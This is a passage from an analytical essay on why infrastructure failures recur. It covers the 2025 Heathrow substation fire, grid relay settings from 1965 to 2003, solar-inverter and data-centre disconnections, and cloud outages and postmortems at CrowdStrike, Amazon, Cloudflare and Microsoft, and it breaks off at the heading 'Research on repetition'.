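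The study covers where people founded new villages, so it does not show that flooded villages moved. People may also have returned to the river for good reasons. It provided water, transport and power for mills, and a family might accept a flood once a century for those benefits. A shortage of good high ground could also have pushed later settlers downhill, but that would produce a steady drift towards the water, not a new retreat after each flood. Seven floods is a small sample, but the repeated timing makes fading memory a fairly convincing explanation.

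### Lessons built into equipment and rules

Medieval settlers had no building codes or flood maps with legal force. An engineer could argue that modern infrastructure doesn't need anyone to remember a disaster, because the equipment, design code and inspection schedule already reflect the lesson. Good evidence supports this argument. The redesigned booster joint did not fail on any of the shuttle's remaining 110 flights, including Columbia's last, even while NASA's wider attention to safety was declining. Con Edison's backup generators worked in 1977, 12 years after the blackout that had prompted the company to buy them.

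The reply is weaker where managers can waive the rule, as they did with Challenger's launch constraint, or where the equipment needs upkeep. An expensive case in Britain in 2025 showed both weaknesses.

### The Heathrow substation fire

North Hyde substation in west London supplies part of Heathrow Airport and tens of thousands of other customers through three large transformers. At 11:21 p.m. on 20 March 2025, one of them failed and caught fire. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, concluded in its *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) that moisture had probably entered a bushing, the insulated fitting that carries a high-voltage conductor into the transformer, and caused a short circuit.

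The fire and flying debris damaged a second transformer, and its protection system disconnected it 28 minutes later. The third, 30 metres away, was unharmed, but it shared a circuit with the second and so went out of service at the same moment. The outage cut off 71,655 customers, and Heathrow closed. The airport had two other supply points, but moving its systems over to them would take an estimated 10 to 12 hours. Its managers knew how long the switch would take and had considered the loss of a supply point unlikely.

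National Grid, which owns the transformers, had evidence of the fault almost seven years before. In July 2018 an oil sample from the same bushing showed moisture in the most serious category. Under the company's guidance, such a reading was a sign of an imminent fault, and staff were supposed to keep the transformer out of service until they had replaced the bushing or taken other precautions. Staff recorded the reading but did not act on it. In December 2020 National Grid issued a clearer procedure for oil samples, but the procedure did not require anyone to review old results.

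The company also postponed basic maintenance on the transformer four times:

- In October 2021 it gave priority to riskier work elsewhere.
- In October 2022 a problem with the neighbouring transformer got in the way.
- In September 2024 a defect at another substation meant that the grid needed North Hyde.
- It moved the next date, in May 2025, to November to make better use of its staff and equipment.

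Each decision was defensible on its own. In 2023 National Grid also lengthened the normal maintenance interval from four years to five, which moved the deadline from March 2023 to March 2024. Basic maintenance does not include a bushing oil sample, but NESO thought the maintenance shutdown would have been an opportunity to take one. Meanwhile, staff checked the transformer every three months for radio interference and unusual heat. They found nothing worrying in December 2024, and the next check was due three days after the fire.

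The company still had the 2018 reading, but it had no effective control to bring the reading back to someone's attention. In Broekema's terms, this was a failure of retrieval, not storage. Keeping more records would not have helped unless someone was responsible for unresolved warnings.

The site's fire protection is a better example of hardening that wore out. The two older transformers, installed in 1968, stood too close together by later standards, with no room for a wall between them. After a review of such sites in the late 1990s, National Grid fitted a fire suppression system in 2002. The system was not working by 2022 and was still out of service in July 2024, when an assessor warned that it would not suitably suppress a fire. National Grid planned to have it repaired or replaced by October 2025. A working system might not have changed the outcome, since the company thinks an explosive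 failure would probably have overwhelmed or damaged it.

The 30-metre gap around the newest transformer worked because it needed no maintenance. The suppression system depended on working pumps, and the oil-sampling rule depended on someone responding to every bad result. Building a lesson into equipment reduces how much people have to remember, but only a few fixes remove that need entirely.

### Inspections after the fire

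The energy regulator, Ofgem, asked for an independent audit of National Grid's substations to find out whether North Hyde was an isolated lapse. DNV (2025), an engineering consultancy, visited 20 of them and checked the company's records. Its findings were mostly favourable. Only about 1% of maintenance tasks had unreasonably long intervals by industry benchmarks, and among the equipment with the most worrying readings, DNV found no repairs that staff had missed through human error.

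The weakest result, however, was for the kind of test that had given the warning in 2018:

| Task | Completed on time |
|---|---|
| Inspections required by law | 96.3% |
| Oil samples from main transformer tanks | 93.8% |
| Routine maintenance | 77.4% |
| Oil samples from bushings | 72.8% (67 of 92) |

DNV pointed out that staff have to shut down a transformer to sample its bushings, so some delay is to be expected. This explains the low figure but does not make the delay safe. Operators of a busy grid can always find a good reason to keep a transformer running for another year.

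National Grid's target allows it to defer up to 15% of maintenance, and it met that target both in DNV's audit and in NESO's figures for transformers. Because the target covers the whole network, the same transformer's maintenance can still be deferred repeatedly. DNV also found that repairs prompted by an inspection had no completion date, so it could not tell whether they were late.

In its *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026), Ofgem asked the company to track deferred work, set target dates for defects, improve bushing sampling and remove any ambiguity from its bushing guidance. National Grid said it had already begun a full review of its oil samples and was improving fire risk assessments at all operational sites.

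Ofgem can also impose penalties. It opened an investigation into North Hyde in July 2025, and Ofgem's *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc and its compliance with obligations* still listed the case as open in March 2026. That month, National Grid agreed to pay £20 million over licence failures at another substation, Harker in Cumbria (Ofgem, 2026). Fines give an owner a reason to keep up maintenance in years without incidents, but target dates address what went wrong at North Hyde more directly, because the 2018 reading would have shown up as overdue work long before the fire if it had carried a deadline.

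## Why fixes suit the last failure better than the next

An organisation can remember a disaster, maintain the repair and still be unprepared, because the next failure may start somewhere else, or even in the repair itself. The relay setting at Niagara that triggered the 1965 blackout was part of an improvement Ontario Hydro had made to its protection system less than three years earlier.

### Three levels of fix

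Repairs differ in how many future failures they protect against. A component fix corrects the part that failed. A class fix corrects every part that could fail in the same way, including parts that other companies own. A general fix limits the damage whatever the cause, for example by shedding load automatically or by keeping equipment that can restart a power station that has shut down.

The 1965 blackout led to component, class and general fixes. *Learning from the Big Blackouts*, in Invention & Technology, reports that Ontario Hydro raised the settings of the Niagara relays within days, a component fix. The Federal Power Commission proposed a class fix, urging the companies involved to check the relay settings on their major facilities at once and review them often. Within two years, the major utilities in the Northeast had installed automatic load shedding, a general fix.

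A simple example shows how much the level matters. Suppose a grid has 50 relays with the same bad setting, and each has a 1% chance of starting a blackout in any year. The chance of at least one blackout is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

Correcting only the relay that failed lowers the chance of a blackout from 39.5% to 38.9%. Correcting all 50 relays removes the risk from bad settings, but not from trees or lightning. A general fix leaves the chance at 39.5%, but if it halves the damage from a blackout, it does so whether the cause is a bad setting, a tree or lightning.

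Owners usually fix the failed component first, for sensible reasons. Investigators can often prove that one part began the failure, as the commission did in six days by reconstructing the power flows of 9 November 1965. One owner is plainly responsible for that part, and the repair may be as simple as turning a dial. A class fix requires other owners, who have had no failure, to look for a weakness. Nobody can name the failure that a general fix will prevent.

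Owners' actions seem to favor component fixes more than investigators' recommendations do. In 1965 the commission wrote that an exact repeat was not the main risk, and most of its advice was broad.

### The Niagara relays

Ontario Hydro installed backup relays at its Beck plant in 1951, in case the primary relays failed. Five years later, one of the plant's lines short-circuited and its circuit breaker failed to open. The failure shut down all generation at Beck and caused a power cut in Ontario and north-western New York.

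In January 1963, after re-evaluating its backup protection, Ontario Hydro modified the relays to disconnect a line if its breaker stuck at Beck or if one stuck at Burlington, further along the route. To detect a fault that far away, the relays had to act at a power level well below what the lines could carry, and the company set them at about 375 MW. The commission's report describes the 1956 outage just before this change but does not state outright that the outage led to it. It very likely did, since the new settings dealt with the kind of breaker failure that had occurred in 1956.

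The setting was harmless in 1963, when the lines carried much less than 375 MW. Demand in Ontario then grew, and in 1965 breakdowns at the new Lakeview power station near Toronto forced the province to import more power. By 9 November the average flow on the first line to trip was 356 MW. That left a margin of 19 MW, or about 5%, so an ordinary fluctuation was enough to trip the line.

Ontario Hydro had made its protection less likely to leave a faulty line connected but, as the load grew, more likely to disconnect a healthy one. Comparing the setting with the actual flow every year would have revealed the problem with very little effort. The commission's advice to keep checking settings was therefore more useful than the new setting, which demand could also have outgrown.

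A less direct warning had come ten months earlier, in January 1965, when a loose connection in a relay circuit at a South Dakota hydroelectric plant cut off 240 MW of generation. The disturbance spread until about two million customers across the Midwest had lost power. Tightening that connection could not have helped Ontario, but a wider review of how small protection faults spread might have.

### Line relays in 2003

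The same class of failure returned in Ohio 38 years later. Many line relays detect a short circuit by dividing voltage by current:

Z = V / I.

A short circuit lowers voltage and raises current, so an impedance relay disconnects a line when the ratio of voltage to current, called impedance, falls below a set value. But impedance also falls on a healthy line that is heavily loaded while voltage is sagging. If voltage drops to 85% of normal and current doubles, impedance falls to about 43% of its earlier value. On 14 August 2003, a backup relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line for this reason, although the line had no short circuit. As the cascade spread, relays also disconnected other lines that had no short circuit, for the same reason.

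In February 2004 NERC asked utilities to review the backup relays on their largest lines. FERC approved a binding standard, PRC-023, in March 2010, six years and seven months after the blackout. Part of the delay was unavoidable because no US reliability standard had legal force until 2007. However, the rule came more than 44 years after the Niagara failure.

Under the standard's best-known criterion, a relay must not disconnect a line that is carrying 150% of its rated current at 85% of normal voltage. The impedance the relay measures, Z, must therefore be able to fall to 0.85/1.5, or about 57%, of its full-load value before the relay acts. The 375 MW setting at Beck would have failed this test badly, since it was below the line's capacity even at normal voltage.

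PRC-023 is a good class fix for large lines because it covers old equipment as well as new. Yet similar trouble soon appeared in transformers. After the blackout in Arizona and southern California in September 2011, investigators found that some owners had set overload protection just above their transformers' emergency ratings, so the transformers disconnected before operators had time to reduce the load.

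### Solar inverters from 2016

By then another device, the solar inverter, had begun to disconnect in large numbers to protect itself. On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage lines. After one of them, about 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped supplying the grid, even though protective equipment had cleared the fault normally.

NERC traced about 700 MW of this to a measurement error. The short circuit briefly distorted the alternating current, so inverters calculated that frequency had fallen below 57 Hz and shut down almost instantly. The grid's actual frequency never fell below 59.8 Hz. Most of the other inverters had stopped injecting current because they were set to do so when voltage was low.

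Manufacturers and plant owners corrected the frequency error by adding a short delay. When another California fire, Canyon 2, caused similar short circuits in October 2017, NERC found no shutdowns due to false frequency readings. But about 900 MW of solar generation still dropped out because of low voltage or very brief spikes of high voltage, which the fix had not addressed.

Texas then had two larger events near Odessa. On 9 May 2021 a fault at a gas-fired plant led to the loss of about 1,100 MW of solar generation, some of it up to 200 miles away. On 4 June 2022 another fault removed about 1,700 MW of solar and 800 MW of conventional generation, together close to the largest sudden loss the Texas grid is designed to withstand. Several of the same solar plants failed both times.

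Grid companies had responded mainly with alerts and guidelines, including voluntary ones that PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, adopted in 2019. In October 2023 FERC's Order 901 required NERC to write binding standards for inverters. The work was so large that FERC divided it into three batches, and NERC filed the second on 4 November 2025, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). FERC approved the central rule in July 2025, almost nine years after Blue Cut. It requires plants to stay connected and keep supporting the grid during brief disturbances. Older plants can claim exemptions if their hardware cannot comply.

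### Data centres from 2024

Data centres caused the opposite problem, a loss of demand instead of supply. On the evening of 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kV line in Virginia. Automatic switches reconnected the line several times in case the fault had cleared, and each attempt caused another dip in voltage. Many data centres count such dips and switch to their own backup supply after too many in a short time. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a presentation for NERC, called this logic "3 strikes you're out".

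Sixty data centres disconnected from the grid, removing about 1,500 MW of demand. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reported that many could not switch back automatically and that the load stayed off the grid for hours. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* notes that they had not planned for losing so much demand at once, which raises both frequency and voltage.

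The data centres' computers kept running, and, according to an article in POWER Magazine, the sites' own records do not show the trouble on the grid as a problem. The owners therefore have little reason to change the settings unless someone requires it.

About 1,500 MW of load dropped out again on 17 February 2025. NERC sent grid companies recommendations that September and found from their replies that most lacked adequate procedures for these loads. It also noted that planning studies had not predicted the losses (NERC, 2026). On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions", such as collecting data centres' protection settings, testing new sites before they start up and installing fault recorders.

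The alert had two large weaknesses. Companies had to reply to it but faced no penalty for ignoring the actions it called for. NERC also sent it to grid planners, owners and operators rather than to the data centres, which were not yet subject to its standards.

Replies were due on 3 August, but on 22 July the same kind of failure occurred on a much larger scale, as Wharton (2026) told PJM's members in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. A connection on a 230-kV line in northern Virginia had overheated, apparently because of badly tightened bolts, and a conductor pulled free. Data centres dropped 2,970 MW of demand, which pushed up the voltage. About a minute later, the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, or 22% of demand in the area served by the utility Dominion. A similar feedback between rising voltage and disconnections had blacked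 out Spain and Portugal the year before.

PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. Dominion inspected the remaining bolts on the line and X-rayed the other connections. Those checks were worthwhile, but they address only the kind of part that failed. The 2024 event began with a lightning arrester and the 2026 event with a bolted joint, so the next could easily begin with something else.

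A class fix is now under way. Six days before the July event, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until the end of the year to submit binding standards. The first standards passed an industry vote in October and apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). In May NERC was considering a threshold of 20 MW and 60 kV, so the final version leaves out more sites. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

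These first standards cover connection requirements and data for computer models. They do not require data centres to ride through a disturbance, which would have helped most in July. NERC expects to add that requirement in 2027. PJM has asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules, which would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply (PJM (2026)). PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event.

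| Equipment | Event | Size | National rule on staying connected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line relays | August 2003 | Helped spread a blackout of 61,800 MW | Approved March 2010 | 6 years 7 months |
| Solar inverters | August 2016 | About 1,200 MW | Approved July 2025 | 8 years 11 months |
| Data centres | July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | Expected in 2027 | At least 2 years 5 months |

Regulators are moving faster on data centres than they did on inverters, and experience with inverters probably helped. PJM compared the two problems after the July event. But engineers had known since at least 2016 that thousands of similar electronic devices could disconnect together after an ordinary fault, and nobody made a binding rule for large electronic loads before they became a danger. In 2016 there was some excuse, because such loads were smaller and grid companies were used to customers deciding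 for themselves when to disconnect. That excuse is weaker now that PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

### General measures in unforeseen events

A fix for one class of failures covers only that class, and the next failure may fall just outside it. General measures are attractive because they can work even when nobody has anticipated the cause.

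Spare capacity and strong connections between utilities can limit the effects of a failure even if nobody foresaw its cause. In January 1964 high winds blew sheet metal into a substation at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Paradise power station, cutting off 1,250 MW. This was not much smaller than the 1,500 MW surge that broke up the north-eastern grid in 1965, though the two shocks were not identical. Neighbouring utilities supplied most of the missing power immediately, and the authority's other plants replaced it within four and a half minutes. Only a small amount of industrial demand lost power, according to the Federal Power Commission.

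Backup power for essential services worked in much the same way during the 1965 blackout, which cut off grid power to about 855 hospitals. Nearly all those outside New York City had some form of standby supply. The commission knew of no patient who had died because of the outage. In the city, fewer than half of about 150 hospitals had adequate emergency power, and police and firefighters had to bring in portable equipment. At four hospitals outside the city, the standby supply did not work, so general measures also need testing.

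Automatic load shedding has perhaps the strongest record. It contained the European disturbances of November 2006, which began after an operator switched off a power line to let a cruise ship pass, and July 2021, which began with a wildfire. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of power from any cause.

Stress tests depend more on what planners imagine. Before the 1965 blackout, planners at the St. Lawrence hydroelectric plant had considered the loss of its lines to Canada and arranged for some generators to disconnect if it happened. During the blackout, five of the 16 generators shut down as planned, and the rest kept supplying local factories and the city of Plattsburgh. Planners at Niagara had not considered losing all five northern lines at once, so the Beck plant there had no such scheme.

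One way to avoid this is to test for consequences instead of causes. Planners can study what would happen if 4,000 MW of demand disappeared in a minute without first explaining how that might occur. NERC took a step in this direction in its 2026 alert, which asked planners to identify which losses of computing load would push the grid outside its limits. Drills can work the same way. After its 1977 blackout, Con Edison began training operators on a simulator, which can give them combinations of faults that have never occurred.

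### The cost of preparing for anything

General measures are hard to fund before a disaster. By 1965, most north-eastern utilities had not installed independent power for restarting their large stations, because they thought a total loss of both their own system and their outside connections was too unlikely to justify the expense. Con Edison bought 32 MW of self-starting gas turbines in the two months after that year's blackout.

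The utilities' reasoning was not foolish, but judging a general measure against one scenario at a time undervalues it. Suppose ten unrelated causes could each black out a city once in 200 years, and restart equipment would save $50 million each time. Against any single cause, the equipment saves an average of

$50 million / 200 = $250,000 a year.

Suppose a piece of equipment costs $1 million a year and saves $2.5 million a year across ten possible causes of failure. It is worth buying, yet it fails all ten assessments if each cause is considered separately. However, nobody knows the real probabilities, and a supplier can justify almost any purchase by adding more hypothetical disasters to the list. Regulators have good reason to ask for evidence, such as how often similar equipment has been useful elsewhere.

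Extra protection can also cause failures. The Niagara relays were a safeguard, and in the 1980s NERC warned that protective schemes on the western grid had become so complex that they were more likely to operate wrongly. Each automatic device that can disconnect customers or equipment needs checking as the grid changes.

No single measure works against every failure. Load shedding could not stop the Iberian blackout of 2025, and it would have been the wrong response in Virginia, where too much demand had already been lost and operators needed to cut generation. A grid therefore needs defences against both a shortage and a surplus of power, and against both low and high voltage. These four conditions are far fewer than the faults that could cause them, so they are a more practical basis for deciding what to buy and what to practise.

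## Cloud and software outages that repeat despite public postmortems

Cloud outages of the same kind keep recurring, sometimes at companies that had already promised to prevent them. Cloud companies correct individual faults quickly, and the large ones publish detailed explanations of their worst failures, often within days. A software company can change the code on all its servers within minutes of finding a fault, while utilities can take years to replace relays or insulate pipes. The repeated outages suggest that slow repairs and poor information are not the main obstacles to lasting hardening.

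### How a postmortem works

A postmortem is an account of an outage, its causes and the promised repairs, usually written by the company that had the outage. The engineers who handled the incident collect logs and messages, reconstruct a timeline and estimate the effect on customers. They then ask why the fault occurred, why testing missed it and why recovery took as long as it did. The company assigns each repair to a team and adds it to an internal task list. Companies write many postmortems for their own staff and publish only some.

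Most large software companies say they write postmortems without blaming individuals, a practice that Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) traces to health care and aviation. Postmortem writers assume that their colleagues acted sensibly on what they knew, and they don't name the person who typed the wrong command. People who fear punishment hide what they did, and dismissing one engineer doesn't stop the next from making the same mistake. But a manager's decision to postpone a repair can also cause an outage, and writers can easily describe the result as a technical gap, which excuses the company as well as its staff.

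Postmortems are much faster than public investigations. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explained a worldwide failure on the day it happened, down to the faulty database query. The NTSB took almost 18 months to finish its report on the Alaska Airlines door panel.

After an outage, the cloud or software company investigates itself and decides what to publish. It usually tracks its promised repairs in a private list, with no equivalent of the NTSB's public files. Customers cannot inspect the repairs, so they may learn that one was unfinished only when the next outage occurs.

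### Changes sent everywhere at once

The usual protection against a bad software update is a staged rollout, which means releasing a change to a small part of the system first and continuing only if nothing breaks. Suppose an update breaks a service with 10 million users, and engineers need half an hour to notice and reverse it. The loss is 5 million user-hours if everyone receives the update at once, but 50,000 if only the first 1% have received it.

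CrowdStrike released updates to its main program in stages, but not the small data files that defined which attacks the program looked for. On 19 July 2024 it sent one of these files to every connected Windows computer that used the product. The program expected 21 values and received 20, so it read invalid memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand. CrowdStrike then promised to release these files in stages too.

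Google Cloud had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a new check to Service Control, the system that decides whether each request is allowed, and released the code region by region from 29 May. The release went smoothly because nothing had yet used the check. Two weeks later someone entered a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle a blank field, so Service Control crashed in every region.

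CrowdStrike and Google had both treated program code as dangerous and data as harmless, although bad data can stop a program too. The Google case also shows that staged rollouts catch only faults that appear during the rollout. A dormant fault can pass through every stage, as the relay setting at Niagara was harmless until the load grew.

Staging also delays updates. If an update passes through five stages with an hour's wait between them, the last customers get it four hours after the first. That delay is trivial for a new button on a web page, but it can matter a good deal for protection against an attack already under way. Companies therefore most want to skip the stages when they release security updates.

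### Hidden dependence on one service

Cloud companies run many copies of each service so that it keeps running when one machine fails. The copies may still depend on the same component, and customers and sometimes the company's own engineers learn of this only when that component fails.

On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon's database service DynamoDB became unreachable in northern Virginia, Amazon's oldest and busiest region. The database was working, but its entry in the internet's address system was empty. Amazon's published account describes a race between two copies of a program that updates addresses. Each copy applies numbered plans, written by a separate program, that list the current addresses.

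1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first copy, relying on its outdated check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The automation could not repair the empty entry, so engineers repaired it by hand, and customers could reach DynamoDB again after about two and a half hours. But Amazon uses DynamoDB to keep track of its own machines, so customers could not reliably start new virtual servers until the following afternoon. TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) put the disruption at over 15 hours and 17 million users, using figures from the technology company Ookla.

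The dependence can reach well beyond computing. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that when Microsoft's email and office services failed in November 2026, chlorine warnings at a German theme-park hotel did not get through, and 15 guests were injured. No postmortem by Microsoft could have warned the hotel, because Microsoft had no reason to know what its customers used email for.

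### Recovery that makes things worse

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 locked out the people trying to repair it. The company said an engineer doing routine maintenance issued a command that disconnected all its data centres from one another. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's address servers then withdrew from the internet, as they were programmed to do when they could not reach the data centres.

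Engineers could not connect remotely, and many of their internal tools had also stopped working. Some had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for about six hours. Once the network was back, the company restored services gradually, because a sudden surge could have overloaded its computers and their power supply. It credited earlier drills for how well the restoration went, though it had never practised losing the whole network.

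Nine months later, the Canadian telephone company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers with a faulty network change. Its engineers also struggled to access the failed network, because the one they used for repairs depended on it.

An overload can also keep a system down after the original fault has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, named this type of failure and described its parts: a heavily loaded system, a trigger, and a feedback loop that sustains the failure. Repeated requests are a common loop. Suppose a database can answer C requests a second, customers send D, and every application tries a failed request r more times. If the overloaded database answers almost nothing in time, it stays overloaded as long as

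(1 + r) × D > C.

If a database has capacity for 1,000 requests, demand is 700 and each failed request is retried once, a fault can raise the load to 1,400. Because this exceeds capacity, a fault lasting a few seconds can stop the service indefinitely. Demand must fall below 500 before the database can recover, even though it handled 700 before the fault. Engineers usually have to turn customers away, much as grid operators shed load.

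Bronson and colleagues argue that the sustaining loop is the real cause, because many triggers can start it. A company that repairs only the trigger makes a component fix. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 such failures at 11 organisations. At least four of Amazon's 15 major outages over the previous decade were of this type.

When DynamoDB came back during Amazon's 2025 outage, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers tried to renew contact with all of them at once. It was so overloaded that each attempt expired before it finished, and engineers had to slow incoming requests and restart parts of the system. DynamoDB had failed in a similar way in the same region in September 2015, when an overloaded internal service could not recover until engineers paused the requests reaching it. Amazon had strengthened that service, but the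 same weakness appeared in a different one ten years later.

### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and filters out attacks, had two global outages 17 days apart. Readers can use its postmortems to compare the changes it promised after the first outage with those it had made by the second.

Cloudflare had already run into this problem in July 2019, when it sent a new firewall rule to all its servers at once. The rule used up their processing power, and websites across the network failed for 27 minutes. The company then promised to release such rules in stages, except in emergencies.

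Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a file that the company updates and sends to its servers every few minutes. The file lists the traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a program. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query that built the list then began returning duplicate entries. The servers had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit, and the software that handles web traffic crashed.

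Finding the cause took almost three hours. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so the query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, coincidentally went down at the same time, and staff suspected an attack. They had most traffic flowing by 14:30, but a backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the control panel for nearly another hour.

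Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, listed four repairs that day:

- Check internally produced configuration files as strictly as customers' input.
- Add more switches for turning off individual features worldwide.
- Stop error reports from using up the servers' resources.
- Review how each part of the traffic software behaves when something goes wrong.

They did not include sending configuration changes out in stages, but Cloudflare told customers over the following days that it planned to stop single updates from causing widespread damage.

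On 5 December, Cloudflare's engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released the main change in stages. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the change, so they turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. They had never used this off switch on the type of rule that ran the tool, and doing so exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes.

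Cloudflare (2025) wrote that the planned changes would have helped, but that it had not finished deploying them. It also called the two triggering changes unrelated. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, described the December outage as the same thing happening again. Both descriptions are fair, because the faulty code was different but in each case a change reached the whole network before anyone could see whether it worked.

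Seventeen days is too short to rebuild how a global network receives its settings, so Cloudflare can't be faulted just for leaving that work unfinished. But it could have restricted the instant system to real emergencies in the meantime. The React protection was urgent, but Cloudflare didn't need to turn off an internal testing tool everywhere within seconds. The company locked down changes to its network only after the second outage.

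### What Cloudflare has repaired since

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published on 19 December, made the repairs the company's first priority and set a deadline of the end of March 2026. The company acknowledged that it had released software in stages but not configuration, and that security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed during both outages, a milder version of Facebook's problem. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that the programme was complete.

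| Repair | On 5 December 2025 | By 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Send configuration out in stages | Unfinished | In use "in most cases", with automatic reversal |
| Tolerate a faulty configuration file | Unfinished | Servers keep the last good file, or fall back on a default |
| Give staff access during an outage | Unfinished | Backup access to 18 key services; a drill with more than 200 staff |
| Prevent unsafe code | Not among the November promises | Compulsory coding rules, with AI tools checking for breaches |
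| Stop error reports from overloading servers | Promised in November; no progress reported | Not mentioned |

The repairs also caused an outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff used to remove these by hand on request. The programme called for automating such risky manual work. On 20 February 2026, a new cleanup task requested the blocks awaiting deletion but left a value empty, so the system returned every block. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Full recovery took just over six hours.

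The system for reversing such changes quickly was still being built. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, observed that Cloudflare was automating a dangerous manual task to make changes safer when it ran into a bug in the automation. As with Ontario Hydro's relays, a measure meant to reduce one risk created another. The damage was limited because the task deleted the addresses one at a time rather than all at once.

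The programme still does well on adoption. It also addresses a whole class of failure, because teams can apply the new staged system to any kind of configuration, not just the two that failed. Its coverage is less certain, because Cloudflare says in one passage that staged release applies "in most cases" and in another that it applies to "all configuration deployments" of certain products, and outsiders cannot check which changes remain exempt. Exemptions matter because the change that caused Cloudflare's July 2019 outage was exempt from staged release.

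It is too early to judge endurance or performance. A list of the year's ten biggest cloud outages, published on 3 December by Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, includes only the February failure from Cloudflare. But Cloudflare had gone more than six years before November 2025 without losing most of its core traffic. At a rate of one such outage every six years, the chance of a quiet seven months is

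e^(−7/72) ≈ 91%

even if the repairs achieved nothing. The company's claim that its new coding rules would have prevented both 2025 outages is plausible, but it wrote those rules knowing exactly which mistakes they had to catch.

### The outages of 2026

The largest software failure of 2026 repeated several known patterns. On 12 November, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed in 74 countries and territories. In its preliminary report, described in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), Microsoft blamed a July update to the servers through which traffic enters its network. Under heavy load, the update made processes wait for one another until a server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft's load tests missed the fault because they concentrated on weaker machines, and it was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.

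The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then an unrelated problem put nearly 14% of the servers out of service, which left each remaining server with about

1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16

times its normal load. Traffic from Teams moved to the same servers and added more. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which hit the same bug. Within two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. This is a cascade of the same form as the one in Ohio in 2003.

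Waiting traffic then overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, a recovery failure that Bronson and colleagues had described five years earlier. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change did not help quickly because the change was months old, so engineers had to write a new update. Reports differ on how long the outage lasted. *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (The Straits Times, 2026) refers to 15 hours of failures, and *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) to nearly 24.

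Other outages that year were a mixture of old and new problems. The companies and officials involved gave the causes below, as reported in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Haranas, Kerravala and Deutscher, 2026).

| Outage | Stated cause | Known pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain, March | Drone strikes on several data centres | Largely new: a military attack on several sites at once |
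| Google Cloud, London, October | A cable fault, then badly configured power controls | Yes: the backup failed when needed |
| Workday, 13 November | An unintended link between disaster-recovery and live systems | Yes: hidden dependence |
| FAA, 13 November | A router fault and overloaded routers; more than 12,000 flights cancelled | Yes: many sites relied on one network |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Too little detail |
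| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | Perhaps a change sent too widely, but too little detail |

Google's London failure resembles one in Ohio in March 2025, when a data centre lost its grid supply and the backup batteries failed. The most recent failures are the hardest to classify because companies have published only a sentence or two about some of them.

US officials have suggested a common explanation for the November failures. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said that companies were patching security flaws on a much larger scale than before, Deutscher reported. AI models have found thousands of flaws in recent months, which leaves less time to prepare each patch. The explanation is plausible, and Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began during this kind of patching. But it fits the two largest November failures poorly, because neither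 Microsoft's account of its July update nor the FAA's account of its routers mentions a rushed security patch.

### Research on repetition

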